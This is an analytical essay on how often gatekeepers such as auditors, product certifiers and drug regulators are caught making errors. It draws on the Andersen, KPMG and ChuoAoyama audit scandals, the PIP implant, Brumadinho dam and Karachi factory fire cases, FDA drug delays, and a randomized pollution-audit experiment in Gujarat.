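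The paper acknowledges that it uses "fraud" loosely. Companies settle these lawsuits before a verdict, partly because directors' insurance does not pay out after a conviction, so the frauds are only alleged. Most of the cases behind the best estimate are restatements, many of which do not involve fraud.

If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with, the extra cases reflect extra fraud, and ordinary detection is better than it looks. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups over 1998–2000 on eight measures and never found Andersen's clients significantly worse once they allowed for size, debt and industry. Half of those measures count detected misconduct, which is weak evidence because a lax auditor's clients could cheat more without getting caught more. The other half are more persuasive because researchers calculate them from patterns in the accounts, whether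 or not anyone has caught the company. Earlier research found more earnings manipulation at clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, than at clients of rival firms' Houston offices, but a separate comparison of Texan companies in the 2023 paper found no such difference.

The second assumption, that scrutiny exposed everything at the former clients, is almost certainly false. About a quarter of them changed audit firm but kept the same partner, who had moved with the account and had little reason to expose his own mistakes. Correcting for this strengthens the finding, because if the new auditors found only 80 per cent of what was there, the ordinary detection rate falls from 33 to about 26 per cent. Enron also raised suspicion of companies that Andersen had never audited, which again makes the ordinary detection rate look higher than it was.

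The small sample is a more serious weakness. The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud rests on 21 cases, and the published ratio is based on seven former Andersen clients and 14 other companies. With five former Andersen clients instead of seven, the estimate would have been 41 per cent. Leaving out communications and transport, where Andersen had an unusually large share of its business, doubles the estimate. Dyck and colleagues say their results are substantially unchanged when they drop industries one by one. That is a fair description of the results for restatements, but it understates the change for auditor-exposed fraud.

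Most of the extra discoveries were probably frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer cases left to find afterwards, but from 2004 to 2006 the two groups had statistically similar rates of exposure.

One third is a rough estimate. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detected share at a quarter. The published version cites Zakolyukina's model of manipulated accounts, which implies a share of only 6 per cent, though for a broader class of offence. Whole categories of misconduct can also go unnoticed until somebody thinks to look. Before 2005, few people outside the companies concerned knew that executives were backdating share options, which means pretending to have received them on a day when the share price was low. Researchers later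 found from the records that at 12 per cent of listed companies, chief executives or directors had received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest, though some of them may just have been lucky.

Most hidden accounting frauds are also hidden false clearances, because an auditor signed the accounts. One exception is the auction house Sotheby's, which fixed prices with its rival Christie's without telling shareholders, but whose accounts broke no accounting rule. A one-in-three chance of surfacing would still be more than enough to meet the deterrence condition, provided that the other terms were adequate.

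### What exposure costs the auditor

American evidence doesn't clearly show how much a damaged reputation hurts an auditor, because investors can also sue. Clients who leave a disgraced firm may doubt its work, or they may fear that lawsuits will leave it unable to compensate anyone. Researchers have therefore looked for scandals in countries where suing an auditor was difficult.

*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines the German arm of KPMG, one of the large international audit networks, after an accounting scandal at its client ComROAD. German law gave auditors substantial protection from shareholders' claims. Around the time of the scandal, shares in KPMG's other clients fell by about 3 per cent relative to what market movements would predict. The fall was larger for companies likely to have the greatest need for a credible audit. More clients than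 usual also dropped KPMG that year.

Both results fit the theory, but neither shows much about how badly KPMG suffered. The fall in share prices was a loss to the clients' shareholders, and it hurts the auditor only if clients leave as a result. Those that left were mostly small, recently listed companies like ComROAD, which probably paid modest fees.

*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) describes a harsher case, the fall of PwC's Japanese affiliate, ChuoAoyama. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, partly by leaving 14 weak subsidiaries out of its accounts. Prosecutors charged three ChuoAoyama auditors, who admitted their part in the fraud. Judge Easterbrook had thought such complicity irrational, and for the firm it may have been. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended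 the firm's audit business for two months, instead of imposing the modest fine that the financial world had expected.

About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, which makes sense if they had more to lose from doubtful accounts. Skinner and Srinivasan also checked who signed the audit reports, because clients might have been following their usual partner to another firm rather than leaving over concerns about quality. Among clients that left between May and July 2006, none of the old signatories reappeared at the new auditor. The following year, once the firm had decided to close, many did.

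The suspension forced many clients to appoint a temporary auditor, so they had already gone through much of the trouble of changing auditors before they decided whether to return. A newspaper exposé without a suspension might have led fewer of them to leave. Around 50 of the clients that did not return went to Aarata, a new firm that PwC had set up, so PwC's network kept some of the business that its affiliate lost.

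PwC seems to have been more alarmed than most of the clients. Its worldwide head flew to Japan to meet regulators and important customers, and it sent senior staff from Britain and America to improve ChuoAoyama's work. It then created Aarata over the objections of ChuoAoyama's leaders, who thought their reforms were enough. A network that shares a name has a motive to police its members, as Tirole's theory of collective reputation would suggest, and unlike most outsiders, PwC could also see inside the firm. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that bad news about ChuoAoyama lowered the share prices of its clients and, to a lesser extent, those of clients of the other large Japanese auditors. Investors apparently blamed ChuoAoyama most but thought other large auditors had problems too.

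Before Kanebo, ChuoAoyama or its predecessor had already played a part in frauds at a retailer, a stockbroker and a bank. The firm survived its suspension, under the new name of Misuzu, and most of its clients stayed. Another scandal a few months later, at the brokerage Nikko Cordial, put it out of business. The firm did eventually suffer for its reputation, but only after several failures had been exposed and a regulator had acted.

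### The argument over Andersen's clients

Andersen is the usual example of a gatekeeper destroyed by the loss of its reputation. On 10 January 2002 it admitted that staff had shredded a large number of Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days, and concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of its audits. Vanderbilt University's own summary of the research, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002), gives the fall as 2 per cent, and as 4 per cent for clients of the Houston office.

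Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, attribute the gap between Andersen's clients and those of the other large auditors to a sharp drop in the oil price at the time and the different mix of industries among Andersen's clients. They explain the gap between Houston and Andersen's other offices the same way, since Houston is the centre of the American oil industry. The Houston result had looked especially convincing because the same office audited Enron.

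Figures that Dyck and colleagues collected for another purpose support the premise that Andersen's clients were more often in energy. Utilities made up 20.5 per cent of Andersen's large clients, against 11.9 per cent for the other four big firms, and the share in oil refining and related extraction was about twice that of the other firms. The drop after the shredding news is therefore poor evidence of lost reputation. That does not prove that investors were indifferent, because movements in energy shares could have masked a real effect.

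Later dates have problems too. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) examines the criminal charge against Andersen on 14 March 2002, and Dyck and colleagues cite it as evidence that clients' shares fell. But by then investors also had reason to think that Andersen might close and that its clients would have to pay for a hurried change of auditor.

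Andersen's earlier scandals may be more instructive. Skinner and Srinivasan report that it paid $27 million over its audits of Waste Management, $110 million over Sunbeam and $217 million over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona. The Waste Management settlement included a then-unprecedented SEC fine. The scandals had some effect, since Andersen began to lose clients in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's troubles became public. Yet in 2001 it still audited about a fifth of large listed companies.

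The detection estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more fraudulent than those of other auditors, and earlier research had found its audits about as rigorous as its rivals'. If that is right, Andersen's ordinary work was about average, and its rivals' clients had a similar proportion of undetected frauds when it collapsed. The rivals lost nothing for those frauds and picked up many of Andersen's clients, while Andersen suffered the most severe reputational punishment in the history of auditing. A court had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice rather than bad auditing, and the Supreme Court later unanimously overturned the conviction.

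### Failures that never became scandals

Studies of ComROAD, Kanebo and Enron all begin with a well-known failure that was widely linked to a particular auditor, so they measure only what happens after an error has been discovered and traced. When an audit misses a fraud that nobody ever finds, there is no announcement date from which researchers could measure a share-price reaction.

This matters when somebody uses the results to argue that auditors have enough to fear. ChuoAoyama lost a quarter of its clients after a major scandal. If another firm would lose the same share, one failure in three surfaces, and one in ten of those (an arbitrary figure) becomes a scandal of that size, the expected loss from a failed audit is less than 1 per cent of the firm's clients. Smaller surfaced failures would add to that, but perhaps not much.

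The selection could also work in the other direction. Partners who watched Andersen disappear may overestimate the chance that it will happen to them, since they can be frightened without calculating an expected loss. Fear of exposure may also prevent many audit failures, leaving few to observe. The studies cannot separate these possibilities, but they can show that some clients and investors care about an auditor's reputation. Skinner and Srinivasan say most earlier research had supported this only weakly.

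### What inspections and partners' names add

A regulator can look for bad audits without waiting for a company to collapse. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to inspect the auditors of companies listed in America. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate left that provision out of the final law.

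The board's inspections bring more audit failures to light, but the law limits what outsiders learn. The board's public reports name the audit firm and describe the audits that inspectors found deficient, but they do not name the companies audited. A shareholder can therefore read that a firm did poor work on one client's revenue without knowing whether she owns shares in that client. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's system of quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months.

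This gives the firm a strong reason to fix problems quickly, because they are published if it doesn't. Inspectors may also get more cooperation when not every weakness they find is made public. But clients and investors never learn about a control problem that the firm has fixed, even if it affected audits for years beforehand. Concern for its reputation therefore gives a firm a reason to respond well to an inspection, but much less reason to do good work before it.

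A scandal at KPMG's American firm offers a test of what happens when clients' names do come out. Someone had leaked confidential information to KPMG about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The leak gave the firm a chance to tidy up those files beforehand, and it suggests that KPMG cared a good deal about its inspection results, even in the form the public sees. McKenna, Pevsner and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, used transcripts from the resulting trial to identify the clients whose audits the leak had compromised. Those clients became more likely to leave KPMG over the next two years, while its clients in general did not. Share prices of KPMG's clients did not react unusually to the first news of the scandal in 2017, but they fell in January 2018, when the authorities announced criminal charges.

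In this case a court had, more or less by accident, produced the list of companies that inspection reports leave out. Being on the list seems to have mattered to the companies, but it is less clear whether they left their auditor because they thought their own audits were poor or because they disliked seeing their names in a criminal trial.

Naming the individual auditor is one way to make audit errors easier to trace. Since 2017, American audit firms have had to disclose which partner led each audit of a listed company. Supporters hoped that partners would take more care if their names were public. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright (2019) compared changes in the affected audits with changes in several comparison groups and found little consistent evidence that the rule had improved audit quality in its first period.

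That is not very surprising, because only outsiders learned anything new from the rule. The client and the partner's colleagues already knew who the partner was. Outsiders can do little with a name until they also learn that an audit went wrong. If two thirds of frauds stay hidden, even always naming the right partner does nothing about them. Names may become more useful as partners build up public records, which an early study could not have detected. Partners do appear to differ. Among listed German companies, the partner in charge measurably affects the quality of the accounts, beyond the influence of the firm and the local office.

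### Compliance advisers

Auditors sign a public document. Companies also pay law firms, accountants and consultants to help them obey the law, but much of that work is never made public. These advisers design systems for reporting misconduct, investigate suspected wrongdoing and, more recently, check companies' claims about racial equity or working conditions. Prosecutors and courts often treat a company more leniently because it hired them.

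Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argue that such advisers are almost always unharmed when a client is disgraced. A shareholder who sues one must show bad faith, which usually requires internal documents that shareholders cannot get. The client's managers have the documents but do not want a court case in which the adviser might reveal what the managers knew. So courts seldom produce the kind of record that identified KPMG's clients.

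Eckstein and Shapira think reputation is a poor substitute because the adviser needs two different reputations. Prosecutors and investors must believe it is diligent, or hiring it would earn the company no credit. But the managers who choose it, like those who hire auditors, may prefer leniency. An adviser can keep both reputations only while outsiders cannot see how it behaves, and Eckstein and Shapira think outsiders can see far less of compliance advice than of auditing. When a compliance programme fails, outsiders have great difficulty finding out what happened and whose fault it was. The managers can defend themselves by citing the expert advice they received, and the experts by citing what the managers told them.

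This argument rests mostly on incentives and legal doctrine, and it does not measure how often advisers do bad work. It may also be too hard on managers, some of whom want a compliance programme that works, if only because they are personally exposed when it fails. Eckstein and Shapira concede that breaking a rule can be profitable even for long-term shareholders, for instance when a factory's pollution harms the people who live nearby rather than the owners. In such cases, giving shareholders better information would not necessarily make advisers stricter.

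Their proposals nevertheless address the right links. They would have prosecutors give a company credit for hiring outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be open about their work. They would also let shareholders inspect company records that show what the advisers did. They suggest capping damages so that fear of lawsuits doesn't make advisers too cautious. They think much of a lawsuit's value would come from the documents it brings out.

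## Cases in which blame came late, was shared, or never came

Certifiers of products and buildings seldom face the yearly public scrutiny that company accounts attract. The three certifiers described here approved things that later injured or killed many people. The press named all three, but none collapsed as Arthur Andersen did.

### Breast implants with the wrong gel

In 1997 TÜV Rheinland, a testing company in Cologne, first certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. It did so as a "notified body", a private organisation authorised under European law to approve medical devices before sale. PIP later began filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared.

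A woman with a PIP implant could not tell which gel was in it. Even a rupture was weak evidence of fraud, because properly made implants sometimes rupture too. The fraud came to light in March 2010, after French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures and government inspectors visited the factory. By then PIP had been selling implants around the world for almost two decades, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018).

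Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV Rheinland's defence that it was hired only to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants. TÜV Rheinland's own *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP gave its auditors extensive paperwork about the declared gel and hid all evidence of the undeclared gel. French criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers and counted TÜV Rheinland among the victims of the fraud.

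The civil courts have found the certifier's role much harder to settle. In 2013 a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeal court cleared the company in July 2015, and hundreds of women had to repay their damages. France's highest court threw out the 2015 ruling in October 2018. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that another court had meanwhile ordered the company to pay a €60 million deposit towards possible compensation for 20,000 women. TÜV Rheinland still called the fraud "undetectable".

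Appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in February 2021, holding that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Finding the mismatch required checking purchase records, but not cutting open any implants. The European Union's Court of Justice had ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to examine a manufacturer's business records, test its devices or make unannounced visits. It also ruled that they must act once they have evidence that a device may not comply, which TÜV Rheinland's account omits.

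In May 2023 France's highest court overturned, wholly or partly, the judgments of three appeal courts that had reached very different results, and sent the dispute to a court in Lyon. Two more rulings followed in January and June 2024. Under these two rulings, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by particular facts, that could have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still cites both rulings.

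The first finding of liability came 16 years after the first certificate, and such a long delay weakens deterrence. A director who discounts the future at the rate used in the earlier example (δ = 0.9) would count a loss 16 years away at about 19 per cent of its size, and she might well have retired by then.

TÜV Rheinland has meanwhile grown. Its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of €2.98 billion, up 9.7 per cent in a year, and calls trust the company's "strongest growth driver". That revenue is for the whole group, so we can't tell from it whether makers of medical devices became wary of the company's certificates.

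### A dam that stood for four more months

The Brumadinho disaster was obvious without an investigation. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a Munich company separate from TÜV Rheinland, declared a dam at an iron-ore mine stable. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale and held back tailings, the wet waste left over from mining. It collapsed on 25 January 2019. iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), a Brazilian news report, puts the number of dead at 272, including two unborn children.

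Vale had to give the national mining agency a stability declaration for the dam twice a year, and without one it would have had to stop operations there. TÜV SÜD therefore had something close to a veto. The bereaved families argue that if it had refused to declare the dam stable, the authorities would have evacuated people and warned the town.

Blame also looked easy to assign because TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had issued the declaration, but the company has given several reasons why the collapse was not its fault. TÜV SÜD (2019) said that the declaration described the dam's condition when Vale received it, and that the accompanying report had warned against drilling, heavy machinery and detonations. Its chief executive at the time told an interviewer that nobody knew what had happened at the dam between September and January and that safety was Vale's responsibility (Insurance Journal, 2019).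 Police had found that Vale set off controlled explosions at a nearby mine every day, and they had not ruled out a connection to the collapse. TÜV SÜD also points out that government inspectors visited two months before the collapse and raised no concerns.

The claimants' case depends on what the engineers knew. Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026) explains that TÜV SÜD based its declaration on a safety factor of 1.09. A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by its load, so a dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing, and this one had a calculated margin of 9 per cent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which documents complaints against companies, summarises the allegation that TÜV SÜD's staff first found the dam less stable than required and then changed the method of calculation. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho*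 (2026) reports that the claimants cite internal documents from May 2018 in which employees warned that the firm could lose its contracts with Vale if it refused the declaration.

If the claimants are right about what those documents mean, the business the staff feared losing was Vale's. TÜV SÜD rejects this account and says the dam was stable when its engineers certified it.

The parties also dispute who inside TÜV SÜD made the decision. The parent company says it had no part in the declarations, which qualified engineers in Brazil drew up. The claimants' lawyer says that the Brazilian staff had doubts and showed a presentation to a German engineer before the firm decided to certify. A Munich court began hearing the engineers in December 2026. According to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*, a Brazilian witness testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German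 colleague. Peters writes in *Entscheidende Tage für die 600-Millionen-Klage gegen den TÜV* that two Brazilian engineers contradicted the claimants on a central point.

That civil case has 1,456 individual claimants, who together with two municipalities want more than €600 million. The German judges must apply Brazilian law and do not expect to rule before 2027. In Brazil, a criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in February 2026. Itatiaia and Misereor's *Brazil* (2026) reports 17 defendants and hearings running into 2027. Munich prosecutors began investigating in 2019 but had charged nobody by December 2026. ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the complaint, warns in *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029. German journalists found that the prosecutors did not go to TÜV SÜD's headquarters for evidence until 2024. The prosecutors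 blame the delay on the complexity of the case and the difficulty of getting and translating Brazilian documents.

TÜV SÜD stopped assessing dams in 2019, and a court barred it from issuing new reports in Brazil. That year its chief executive said orders had not suffered. TÜV SÜD's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, its annual report, shows revenue rising from €2.67 billion in 2021 to €3.64 billion in 2025. Most of the group's customers don't buy dam inspections, and someone who needs a boiler checked in Bavaria may see no reason to go elsewhere. A careless dam inspector may therefore put only the firm's dam business at risk.

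The disaster has still been costly for TÜV SÜD, which initially expected about €100 million in damages, legal fees and other expenses. That is nearly half of its 2025 earnings before interest and tax, and the €600 million claim equals almost three years of earnings at that level. A special committee of its supervisory board met five times in 2025 to deal with the collapse. Any care the directors now take is probably due more to the courts than to clients leaving.

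### A certificate three weeks before the fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that the Italian certifier RINA had given the factory an SA8000 certificate three weeks before the fire. SA8000 is a voluntary standard for working conditions, and companies are certified after an audit of their policies, procedures and documents.

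Such a short interval should make attribution easier. TÜV SÜD can argue that something happened to the dam between September and January, but if bars had been fitted to a whole factory's windows in three weeks, someone would remember it. A manager could, however, unlock a door for the auditors and lock it again when they left.

Several parties could be blamed for the fire. The owners ran the building, the local authorities were supposed to inspect it, and the German clothing chain KiK bought most of the factory's output. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018), RINA had also used a subcontractor. In 2020 a court in Karachi convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Arson would explain the fire but not why the workers were trapped, which an audit of working conditions might have prevented.

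KiK agreed in 2016 to pay about $5 million to the injured and bereaved. A German court dismissed a separate claim against it in 2019 because the families had sued too late. The families and their supporters brought a complaint against RINA to the Italian contact point of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies provide for complaints and mediation, but a contact point can only recommend a payment, not order one.

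Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the groups behind the complaint, says in *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* that after months of mediation RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and committed the company to better audits. The procedure ended in December 2020, more than eight years after the fire. The group's *Italy* (2020) reports that the contact point recommended a "humanitarian gesture". Because the procedure was not a trial, it produced no binding judgment on whether the audit had been negligent.

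RINA still operates as an international certifier. It is best known for classifying ships, and shipowners have little reason to care how it audits garment factories. Factory owners might care even less. An owner who wants a certificate to satisfy a foreign buyer has a reason to leave RINA only if the buyer stops accepting its certificates, so the buyers' reaction would matter more than that of RINA's own clients.

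### What the certifiers said they had been hired to do

The three failures surfaced at very different speeds. The problem with PIP's gel stayed hidden for years because the damage looked like ordinary wear. The dam's failure came to light within months, and the fire within weeks. But early discovery did not settle blame quickly. Everyone knew at once who had certified the dam, but the courts are still deciding whether the certifier was to blame.

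Much of the disagreement is about the scope of the work. TÜV Rheinland says it checked a production system and not the product. TÜV SÜD says it described a dam as it was on a particular date, subject to conditions the owner had to respect. RINA could make a similar argument, because SA8000 concerns a company's management and is no substitute for a fire inspection. Its argument would be the weakest of the three, because the standard is supposed to ensure a safe workplace, and a workplace with locked exits is not safe.

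These defences have some merit. No certifier can check everything, and one that had to pay for all its clients' failures would charge more than most clients could afford. But a patient who sees an approval mark is likely to think that somebody has looked at the implant. The certifier profits from that impression when it sells the mark, then relies on the narrow terms of its contract when something goes wrong.

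A narrow contract can therefore make later harm harder to blame on the gatekeeper. If the alarm laboratory in the earlier example had agreed with the manufacturer to test alarms only in dry air, the investigator would have found a complete file and no skipped test. The tenants would have been hurt just as badly, but the laboratory could truthfully have said that it made no mistake. Later European rules on medical devices address part of this problem by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, whatever the contract says.

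### Victims whom nobody can name

Even when blame came late in these cases, there were injured people to demand it. Some errors have victims who don't know they were harmed. The approval of new medicines is the standard example.

If a regulator approves a harmful drug, some patients fall ill. Doctors can often connect the illness to the drug, and the patients can be identified and can sue. If the regulator instead holds back a useful drug for three years without good reason, the delay amounts to a false alarm for as long as it lasts, and people die who would have lived with the drug. Their death certificates give the disease as the cause. A statistician may be able to estimate that 5,000 people died because of the delay, but usually nobody can say which 5,000, because some patients would have died even with the drug. This harm is counterfactual, meaning that people can see it only by comparing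 what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had held up the American application because she thought the evidence of the drug's safety was inadequate. Her caution became famous because other countries had approved the drug, so Americans could see the harm she had prevented. The disaster led Congress to pass a law in 1962 requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

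The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the law's cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law. To predict how many would have appeared without it, he projected the earlier relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the market. He found little sign that drugs introduced after the law were better on average, and concluded that it had cost patients considerably more than it saved them.

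Peltzman's method shows why this kind of harm rarely causes a scandal. Children injured by thalidomide could be identified, but the missing drugs exist only in a projection, which critics can reject. For instance, the number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and scientists may have used up the easier discoveries. Peltzman also judged the value of drugs partly by how much of them people bought. That works badly if doctors and patients cannot tell whether a drug works, which was the reason for requiring proof.

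Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), explains the agency's behaviour largely by its concern for its reputation among doctors, politicians, companies and patients. The agency's power depends on their belief that it protects the public, and withdrawing a drug means admitting that the original approval may have been a mistake. A delay is easier to correct, because the agency can approve the drug a year later without admitting a mistake. Concern for reputation makes such a regulator careful, but mainly about the mistakes its audiences will notice.

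### When patients could see the delay

Patients can sometimes make the harm from delay visible. In the 1980s people with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, knew that they were ill and would probably die within a few years. Many lived in the same few cities, and some followed the drug trials closely enough to know which treatments were waiting for approval. On 11 October 1988 the activist group ACT UP besieged the FDA's headquarters near Washington. Some protesters carried mock gravestones blaming the agency for deaths. Television cameras filmed the protest, so the public could see people affected by the delay who would otherwise have been only a statistic.

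Later that month, the FDA published rules to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening diseases, and in 1992 it introduced "accelerated approval". This lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early indicator, such as a blood measurement, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. The protests contributed to these changes by making it much harder for officials to treat waiting as the safe choice, but the Reagan and Bush administrations also wanted less regulation.

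The example limits the argument about invisible victims without refuting it. People who will have a heart attack in three years do not know it yet, so they cannot protest. Carpenter found in a 2002 statistical study that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had received more press coverage and when the organisations campaigning on it were richer. Neither press coverage nor an organisation's wealth is a good measure of how many people will die because of a delay.

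Some activists also came to worry about the opposite error. In 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to approve saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs, without a larger trial. They feared that early approval would leave patients taking drugs that nobody had properly tested. Unlike most people who rely on a gatekeeper, they could weigh the two dangers against each other because their own members faced both.

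### Leaning towards the hidden error

Drug regulators and paid certifiers have reasons to err in opposite directions. Suppose a drug would kill 100 people if it were bad and save 100 if it were good. An official who weighed all the lives equally would approve it whenever the chance that it was bad was below 50 per cent. Now suppose the official cares only about blame, and the public sees all the deaths from a bad approval but only one in ten of the deaths from a wrongful refusal. This official would approve the drug only if the chance was below about 9 per cent.

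A certifier paid by manufacturers faces the reverse situation, since its clients protest every wrongful refusal but perhaps only one wrongful approval in ten comes to light. If both errors would harm the certifier equally once noticed, it gains by approving any product with less than about a 91 per cent chance of being bad. These numbers are invented, and conscience or legal liability would move both thresholds back towards the middle. But in both cases partial feedback pushes the gatekeeper towards the error that the people it depends on are less likely to notice.

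Better information about one kind of error can therefore make decisions worse. If journalists reported the victims of bad drugs even sooner, and nobody counted the victims of delay, the official's threshold would fall below 9 per cent. But the same publicity about wrongful approvals would improve a lenient certifier's decisions.

In the spring of 2019, soon after the Brumadinho dam collapse, Brazil's mining agency shut down dozens of dams because they had no valid stability declaration. Engineers had presumably become much more reluctant to sign these declarations. They may have earlier approved dams they should have refused, or they may have now refused sound dams out of fear. If a dam stays standing after such a refusal, that does not prove it was sound, since it may have survived only because the owner stopped using it.

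External evaluators of AI models depend on the developer's goodwill, and in that respect they are more like certifiers than drug regulators. But if an evaluator's funders or staff worry mainly about catastrophe, they may forgive false alarms more readily than missed dangers. Whether an evaluator is biased towards raising false alarms or missing dangers therefore depends on whose support it most needs to keep.

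### Disasters select themselves

PIP, Brumadinho and Ali Enterprises, like the audit scandals, are a poor sample of ordinary work because only large failures become famous. If a dam with a safety factor of 1.09 stays up, no court asks an expert whether 1.09 was enough. Nobody can tell from a collapse how many other dams had equally doubtful stability declarations, or how many careful engineers refused to sign one.

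The selection of cases may also exaggerate how hard it is to assign blame. A certifier that plainly made a mistake has good reason to settle quickly, and a quick settlement leaves little public record. Cases that last ten years and cross several borders leave thousands of pages, partly because blame was unusually hard to assign. But claimants with less evidence or less money may never get to court, so the selection could equally make blame look easier to assign than it is.

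Hindsight is a further problem, because the mismatch in PIP's purchase records looks obvious to a judge who already knows about the fraud. An auditor in 2005 saw it, if at all, among many other figures that failed to match for innocent reasons. Judging whether an ordinary, competent auditor would have caught it would require giving the same files to auditors who did not know about the fraud.

The growth of TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland is also weak evidence that reputation did not matter. Both might have grown faster without a scandal, and their rivals may have become more careful after reading about the scandals. These cases do show that a certifier can be publicly linked to hundreds of deaths or thousands of injuries and still prosper years later. Learning how often certifiers are wrong would require more than these cases, because somebody would have to recheck certificates that have caused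 no trouble.

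## Experiments that reveal whether inspectors were right

Researchers can independently recheck a small random sample of the certificates that have caused no trouble. This is called a back-check, and it shows whether the first inspector reported truthfully. In a planted-fault test, researchers hide a fault and record whether inspectors find it. Both methods let them count false clearances that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Researchers can also change the inspectors' incentives and observe the effect, whereas Dyck and colleagues had to wait for an audit firm to collapse.

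### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered the more polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. An audit team visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

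The regulator could strike off an audit firm that filed false reports, every team had to requalify every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely looked at them. Some plants and auditors said that a report could be bought for $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

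Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
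2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

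The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems. The figures below cover all the pollutants together, and those for the reformed system are approximate because they are sums of the paper's statistical estimates.

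| Share of readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the ordinary system, 44 per cent of readings were really over the limit, and auditors reported about two thirds of those as legal. Under the reform, they reported about one in seven of the over-limit readings as legal. Both fractions are slightly too low if auditors also reported some legal readings as over the limit, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out when the reported and true totals are compared.

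A single mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied, because a plant's emissions vary from week to week. But chance doesn't explain the pattern in the auditors' numbers. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors in the ordinary system reported 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit and 7 per cent over it. Back-checks found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants. They had no reason to make a clean client look dirtier, so some of them were probably writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

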